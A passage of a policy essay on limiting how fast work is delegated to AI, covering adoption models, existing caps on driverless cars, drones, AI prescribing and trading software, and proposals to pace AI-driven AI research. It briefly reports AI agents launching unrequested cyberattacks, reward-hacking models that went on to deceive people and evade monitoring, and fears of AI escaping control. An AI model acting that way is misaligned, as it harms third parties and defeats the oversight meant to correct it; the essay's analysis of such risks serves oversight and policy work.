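*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors that adopt it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous at the start. If it is dangerous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. The damage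 ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

With these figures, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. At 2.6% growth, the formula gives no adoption for 18 years, then 3% of sectors by year 20, 29% by year 30 and 78% by year 40. A constant limit of 5 percentage points a year would be much too loose for the first two decades and about right in the fourth.

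The result depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is hard to accept for AI. If people learn mostly from use, 18 years of waiting would teach them very little, and a few early trials in places that can switch back would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman mention such experiments as a subject for later work and acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they chose.

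### Objections to any number

Delegation can still reach a high level under a slow rate limit. At three percentage points a year, an office that starts at 30% reaches 90% in 20 years. The delay is useful if the office spends it training reviewers and running its drills, but the limit doesn't require this. It would help to add a stop at 50%, which the office would reach after six years and eight months and could pass only by showing that it can still take the work back.

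Delay can also harm people. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and their workload fell by 44%. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers annually at that rate. Phasing the system in evenly over 20 years would give up half of the extra detections over that period, or about 1,400. The trial did not measure deaths. Clinicians remained responsible for the final decisions, so a cap on delegation would not necessarily have delayed this system. It would delay AI that acts alone, such as an eye-screening system for people with diabetes that reached 87% sensitivity in a trial without a specialist checking its results.

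If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, capping delegation increases an office's mistakes. If clerks get 5% of cases wrong and AI gets 3% wrong, keeping 100 cases a day with the clerks means two extra wrong decisions a day. Naito replies that total failures can still rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. This applies to patent applications but not to an office with a fixed caseload. A better reply is that the 3% may be wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system for predicting sepsis before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then found that it missed two thirds of cases, which no clinician could have worked out from one patient at a time. The argument for withholding a task from AI is weak if an outsider has measured the AI's error rate on that task and continues to measure it.

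Nobody knows how much total delegation is safe for a whole society, so a cumulative budget at that scale can't claim to be scientific. This is a much weaker objection to a pace based on oversight capacity or a level based on a drill, since neither requires knowing how much delegation is dangerous. But even a provisional number can do harm if people treat it as settled. For example, the limits on how fast to correct blood sodium came from a handful of cases and may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Any cap on delegation should therefore have an expiry date and a list of the measurements that would raise or lower it.

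A uniform cap ignores differences between tasks and between the people who do them. AI helped the less experienced doctors in Norway and made no clear difference to the experienced ones, so a single limit would have been wrong for at least one group. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the same tax on every sector can't produce the best outcome unless the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. That condition may not hold, since a social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that harms everyone else. They suggest barring the new technology from the most harmful sectors until the risk is low enough, while letting the others choose whether to use it. This is another reason to cap the benefits office's three classes of decision separately, with a low cap on refusing someone an income and perhaps none on changing an address.

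## Numerical caps already placed on automated systems

Governments have set numerical caps on some automated systems without first deciding how much delegation would be safe in general. Each cap covers a single kind of machine or decision, in a field where the operator already needs permission.

### Cars without pedals

New cars in the United States must meet federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver, for instance by requiring a brake pedal. The Secretary of Transportation can exempt a manufacturer from a standard, but the statute, published on the government's govinfo site, generally allows this for at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period. One way to qualify is to show, with a detailed analysis, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, these exemptions last up to two years, and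 each vehicle must carry a permanent label naming the standards it doesn't meet, so an inspector can tell which vehicles count toward the cap.

The cap limits sales, so it is a rate-of-change limit and doesn't restrict the total number of exempt vehicles on the road. A company that kept renewing its exemption and sold 2,500 vehicles a year would have 25,000 on the road after a decade, if none were scrapped. The number also has little to do with AI. According to the U.S. Code (2018), Congress created the exemption in 1968 and had last amended the section in 1998.

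Nuro, which made a small delivery vehicle with no room for a driver, received an exemption in 2020 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless passenger car in July 2026, as Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports.

Congress has considered much higher caps. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that, but the Senate never passed it. A 2026 House proposal would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles per manufacturer. PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, updated during the 2025–2026 Congress, still lists the limit as 2,500.

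The government can also loosen the cap without changing the number. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). A car that meets the revised standards needs no exemption, so it wouldn't count towards the 2,500. This resembles the relabelling of Australian mortgages, except that here the regulator would do the relabelling.

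A manufacturer might also not apply for an exemption. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need official approval before selling a model. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that the federal safety regulator was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on Austin streets without going through the exemption process.

The more basic weakness is that the cap counts vehicles that lack standard equipment, such as steering wheels and pedals. Waymo built its robotaxi fleet from cars that have both, so it needed no exemption, although AI makes the driving decisions in a Waymo just as it does in a Zoox. The cap is therefore close to useless as a measure of delegation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the administration as developing rules on how driverless cars behave in traffic, which would at least concern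 the driving.

State and city permits come closer to limiting the activity itself, and a permit office can tighten a cap in days, whereas changing the federal cap takes an act of Congress. In August 2025, New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In August 2023, after a fire engine and a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise collided, California's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, running no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Two months later, after another Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits.

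### Drones in the air at once

American drone operators generally have to keep their aircraft in sight unless they get a waiver. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing the waivers with standing rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls the plan the most significant development in commercial drone regulation since 2016. Under the proposal, a company with a permit could operate at most 100 package delivery drones at once, according to the trade site DroneLife. The limit for farming, surveying and government work would be 25. Permit holders would also have to keep their drones over less densely populated areas.

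This is a fairly soft level threshold, because a company that outgrows its permit's 100-drone limit can apply for a certificate, for which the FAA would review the operation more closely. Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* explains that certificate holders would need a safety management system and a training programme.

A limit for each company makes sense if the worry is that one operator will lose track of its fleet. It does less to prevent collisions, which depend on how many drones all the companies fly in total. A hundred drones can form 4,950 pairs. If ten companies each fly 100 over the same area, all within their limits, there are 499,500 pairs, about a hundred times as many. Most pairs never come near each other, but the example shows why the FAA also needs rules for keeping aircraft apart.

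It is not yet known whether the final rule keeps the proposed fleet limits. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December. The FAA had received over 3,000 comments on the proposal. When it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked in its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* about right of way and how aircraft signal their position. This suggests that fleet size was not its main concern, but it is weak evidence about the final numbers.

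### A count that loosens oversight

In Utah, physician oversight of an AI prescriber decreases as its patient count rises. Since October 2026, the company Nolla Health has been allowed to use an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. The AI chooses from preapproved treatment pathways and doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. Other accounts agree on the patient numbers but not on the details of the reviews.

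| Stage | Patients | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | A physician approves every prescription in advance | Two physicians independently approve every prescription in advance |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
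| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample each week | A physician reviews 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

The total in a cumulative budget measures exposure, and the activity must stop when it reaches the limit. Nolla's total instead measures experience, and reaching 100 patients makes more delegation possible. Under the drone permits, a rising count is a sign of greater risk, while Utah treats it as evidence of safety. Either approach can be right, since the 500th patient adds both a little evidence and a little exposure.

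Under the definition of delegation used for the benefits office, the AI's share of prescribing decisions in this pilot is zero in the first stage. It rises to 100% at the start of the second, when physicians review prescriptions only afterwards. A cap of 5 percentage points in any 12 months would have prohibited that increase. This would have been hard to justify, since the pilot covers one mild condition and, at first, a few hundred volunteers.

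The pilot must meet other conditions besides the count before it moves to the next stage. ABC News, citing the company, reports that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Each move also requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These tests are better at catching common errors than rare ones. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 prescriptions is about 6%. But if the AI seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the pilot would probably still reach its third stage. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but a pilot for blood thinners would need to count many more patients.

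The agreement target is also modest. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the system could meet the lower target without improving. The target works as a check that nothing has gone wrong.

The pilot has an end date, which few of the other caps have. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from launch. It binds Nolla to the safety protocol in its proposal, but the parties can amend that protocol if they all sign. The contract can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed federal permission first.

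Utah had already tried a similar method with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which physicians review a random sample of about 10%. Because each class is counted separately, a good record with one doesn't exempt the AI from checks on another. Rarely prescribed classes also stay under full review for longer. A class with five renewals a week would take 50 weeks to reach 250.

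About three months after the launch, every Doctronic renewal still needed a practitioner's authorisation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board objected to the pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The AI office declined to suspend the pilot, partly because physicians were still overseeing that phase. That reason is sound for the first phase but won't apply to the later ones.

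Utah may write its own test of proper review into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) analyses a draft from 24 November 2026 that would require a clinician to evaluate each output, with the authority to reject it, before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time or information wouldn't count. Clinical AI that acts without such a review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Nolla's. The draft's test is almost the same as the one an inspector would need at the benefits office, which suggests that legislators can write a usable definition of delegation, at least for one profession.

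### Knight Capital and the sum of small orders

Stockbrokers have had to limit their software for longer. Since 2011, the market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers that trade directly on exchanges to automatically block orders that look like mistakes, for example because they are far too large. Brokers must also automatically block any order, however small, that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset total of credit or capital. Each broker, not the SEC, sets the total, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

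A failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, showed on 1 August 2012 why the second kind of limit matters. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, a signal meant for the new code reached that server and activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

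The function split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the completed shares, and nobody had retested the function since. Without the running total, it kept sending orders.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no sensible limit on the size of a single order would have stopped them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

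Knight did have a limit on the total. The account in which the unwanted shares collected had a maximum position of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million within the first second. Staff relied on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, so they had to know them already. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this made it worse because the old function then started on those too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

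A trading position is an accumulated amount, like the extent of delegation, so the broker's limit is a level threshold. An AI agent's small purchases would add up as Knight's orders did. With a limit of $500 on each purchase and no limit on the total, the agent could spend $2 million in 4,000 permitted purchases. Software has to enforce a limit on the total as well, because a person who reads a report at the end of the day will be hours too late.

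### What general-purpose AI lacks

All these caps depend on units people can count without much argument, such as cars, drones, patients or dollars. Even then, the count can fail to measure what matters, as with Waymo's pedals. A general-purpose AI model may suggest a recipe in one conversation and decide who loses a job in the next, and no agreed unit covers both.

The caps also depend on a body that can refuse permission. Nolla couldn't legally have its AI prescribe without an agreement. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah's AI office can't grant one alone because the agency that regulates the industry has to take part. In most places, a manager who wants AI to rank job applicants or set the staff rota doesn't need permission.

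Finally, each cap applies to a company that the regulator can identify. With general-purpose AI, control is often divided among the developer of the model, the company that builds a product on it, the employer that buys the product and the worker who chooses its settings. A developer that lets people download its model can't count the copies in use. Utah's draft law would treat anyone with the practical ability to deploy, configure or disable an autonomous clinical system as a health care provider whom patients can sue. That would make it easier to find someone responsible for a harmful prescription, but it wouldn't produce a total number of decisions, because several companies might count the same decision, or each might leave the counting to the others.

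A cap is therefore easier to apply to a particular use of AI than to a model. The benefits office is a good candidate because it has numbered cases, a ministry overseeing it and sole responsibility for its decisions. Hospitals, banks and airlines are also good candidates because they already answer to regulators. But caps in those fields would leave out most management, advertising, news and companionship. People need no licence to hand decisions to AI in these areas, and much of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen there.

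## Limiting how fast AI is used to build AI

Some AI companies have asked for a limit on how fast they delegate their own work to AI. They use AI models to write code, run experiments and increasingly to choose what to try next, to build better models. Only a handful of companies do this at the frontier, so a regulator could easily find them, unlike all the managers who let AI draw up staff rotas. The proposals are also unusually specific, with waiting periods in days and limits on a number the companies already measure.

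### The loop

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places it on a spectrum in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make their chips calculate more efficiently or to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

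In one Anthropic test, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The models are worse at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and its best model suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

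Each better model can speed up work on the next, but the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 28% of the original time, so the company works 3.6 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has become such a bottleneck. It limits speed by accident, and a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to remove it.

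### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's AI R&D has sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the assessment's main result. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

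METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

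The estimate is uncertain, though. Other ways of analysing the same tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

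Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at a factor of two. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor was already above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations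 of current ones.

Meeting the threshold did not stop Anthropic from developing more capable models. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, and it is not a cap. Three weeks later Anthropic announced a short waiting period and a delay to its next model, but Amodei presents the company's new measures as voluntary.

A company could turn the warning into a limit by promising to slow down until the factor fell below two. It would then have a strong reason to prefer the analysis that gives 1.4 to the one that gives 2.9, so an outsider would have to choose the method in advance. The baseline would also have to stay fixed, because if the company compared each year's pace with the previous year's, it could double its speed every year without the factor ever exceeding two.

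### Fourteen days or ninety

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

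In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a markedly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

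To find the largest possible effect of a wait, suppose that a company needs g days to get from one generation of models to the next and that all such work stops during a wait of w days. Each generation then takes g + w days, so the pace falls to this fraction of what it was:

g / (g + w).

With 90 days between generations, a 14-day wait cuts the pace to 87% of what it would be without the wait. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, cuts it to 55%. The same wait slows the pace more when the time between generations is shorter.

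| Days between generations without a wait | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87% | 55% |
| 30 | 68% | 29% |
| 10 | 42% | 12% |

The best argument for a fixed wait between generations of AI is that it has more effect as development speeds up. If each generation took 10% less time than the one before, the interval would fall from 90 days to 11 after 20 generations. Adding a 14-day wait to each interval would hardly matter today, but by then it would more than halve the pace. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

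The real slowdown would be smaller because older models keep working during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does. The company then loses only part of each waiting day, and a generation takes

g + w(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model is 20% faster, so that s is 1.2, a 14-day wait adds 2.3 days to a 90-day generation and cuts the pace only to 97%. A 75-day wait adds 12.5 days and cuts it to 88%. If the new model is twice as fast, the same waits cut the pace to 93% and 71%. A wait therefore slows progress most when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

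Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait for each new AI model delays artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people) by 126 days in all, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and neither delay comes close to that. The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but the delays are short because the best AI model a company may already use is only slightly behind the one that is waiting.

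Whether 14 days is enough also depends on what people have to do in that time. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question, how AI affected the company's pace. A comparable review of a new model would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. After the wait, Anthropic may delegate as much of its research to the model as it likes, whatever anyone has found, so the rule doesn't cap how much Anthropic delegates or set how much of that work people must check.

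The wording also leaves gaps. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends and applies to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording might not cover a model that a company uses before training ends. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. The American air pollution rules had this problem when they exempted small contributions one plant at a time. A better rule would compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small upgrades add up.

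### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. If it takes six more generations to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and all progress halts during the waits, they would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's model gives less than half that delay, so Häggström's figure is, if anything, generous. Under Häggström's assumptions, six waits of 75 days would delay it by up to 450 days, or about 15 months.

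Häggström compares Amodei's proposal to slow down to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. The comparison fits if AI becomes uncontrollable at some fixed level of capability, because a slower car still reaches the edge. It fits less well if the danger is that people fall behind, as in rate-induced tipping, where a system fails only because conditions change faster than it can adjust. Amodei describes this second danger when he worries that AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. A speed limit can prevent that harm if it is low enough and people use the extra time to catch up. Nobody knows which description of the danger is right, and both could be.

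*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei also argues that a leading company can push competitors to adopt better practices, for instance because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. But that argument works best for the leading company, and Amodei admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

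In September Amodei gave a further reason why a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the present risks. Today's models show these behaviours, so extra time to study them is more useful. The same reasoning could justify delaying a pause again, since next year's models will be even more useful to study.

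Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

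Many employees of AI companies want the option of a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, 1,134 of them signed a statement on pacing, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the number at more than 1,300, from every leading US company. The signatories ask the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't call for a slowdown now or name a speed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

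### A ceiling that rises

OpenAI prefers to limit how capable models are. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to measure capability with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. The loss is the average

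loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Nobody knows how close to that real text allows a model to get.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these figures must be losses. If the losses are per token and use natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%. During this seemingly small gain, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics.

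Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added on 30 November that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They don't specify in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

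A fixed minimum on loss limits how capable models can be, because lower loss means a better model. It limits how fast they improve only if something controls when the minimum moves, such as a schedule. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.05 a year on average since 2022. If the minimum started at 0.80 and fell by 0.02 a year, models could not reach 0.70 for five years, compared with two years at the earlier average pace.

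The other way is to let companies take each step only after they meet a safety milestone, so that capability can't advance faster than the safeguards. A company that met several milestones in one week could still make a large jump, so a minimum interval between steps would help. Without a schedule or milestones, companies would probably move the limit whenever they came close to it. As publication approached, the US Census Bureau did much the same with its privacy budget.

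### What perplexity misses

Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. Most of the objections arise because loss measures only the first stage.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures in response and set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The first is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. The figures for OpenAI's models below come from two Chinese reports on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). The capability scores are from Anthropic's index.

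| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 130 to 140 while the loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Under a speed limit on loss, that period would have counted as almost no progress.

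Kaplan's second drawback is that a company can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. An extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones are possible. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that it may not even be clear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

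The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its makers did not intend. 极客慢生活 cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

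This is the most serious of the three problems because it would arise even if companies obeyed the limit honestly, and it could make models more dangerous. The other two mean that the limit might do too little. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures could work alongside the waiting period.

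### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a fixed limit. The analysis covers 19 open-weight models (which anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula based only on each model's perplexity and release date predicts its capability score well. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

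If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A 75-day wait could slow progress about as much if all work stopped, but far less if older models kept working. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, especially once companies can improve their models only through later training and by letting them think for longer. Companies would put more money into both, and progress could then continue at more than 52% of its speed without a limit.

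Another problem is that companies barred from training better models may keep discovering better methods, which accumulate unused. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could use them to catch up very quickly when the limit ends or it decides to break the agreement. A waiting period also stores up progress, though less of it, as finished models that nobody may yet use for research. Lifting a limit in small steps would avoid the worst of this. For the same reason, a cap on delegation shouldn't let an office save up unused allowance for years.

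Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable outside party judges compliance. They think companies could improve the rules over time and that delay is valuable even if faster progress follows. They would also like to limit research into better pretraining methods. But they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent the loop from closing.

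### Doubts about pacing

The argument that pacing is unnecessary rests on doubts about the acceleration. Fist and Khan, who favour preparing for a slowdown, call the effect of automation on the speed of AI progress still unclear. An independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Shortages of computing power or data could also hold progress to its current rate even if AI did nearly all of the research. METR's later estimate weakens this argument where Anthropic is concerned, but its figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included is much less dramatic. If these doubts are right, a waiting period would do little harm, since it would only delay by a few weeks the use of a model that hardly speeds up research. A perplexity limit would do more harm, because it makes a model less useful to everyone.

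Slowing AI could also mean that more people die of diseases before a cure is found, if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Anthropic adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

Fist and Khan think a well-designed limit could avoid much of the downside and need not slow innovation as a whole. They would identify the research activities that pose severe risks and set thresholds only for those. Companies would move staff and computing power from these activities to safety research and to practical uses of existing AI, such as in medicine. Fist and Khan also fear that without preparation, politicians would react to a crisis with something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Their plan depends on researchers and chips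 being about as useful in other work, which is more plausible for chips than for researchers. They also want the United States to extend its lead in AI, which is hard to do while slowing the companies responsible for that lead.

Other critics think the current measures are too weak to matter. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". But Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures and wants every leading developer to do the same.

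None of these proposals limits the share of AI research that AI does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that this share, and whether companies are getting better at monitoring their systems, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Capping the share would directly limit delegation, but an outsider would first have to define "research done by AI", and Anthropic's share is low or high depending on the definition. A waiting period avoids that dispute because an inspector needs to know only when training ended and what the model worked on in the following days.

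## Enforcing a cap on delegation

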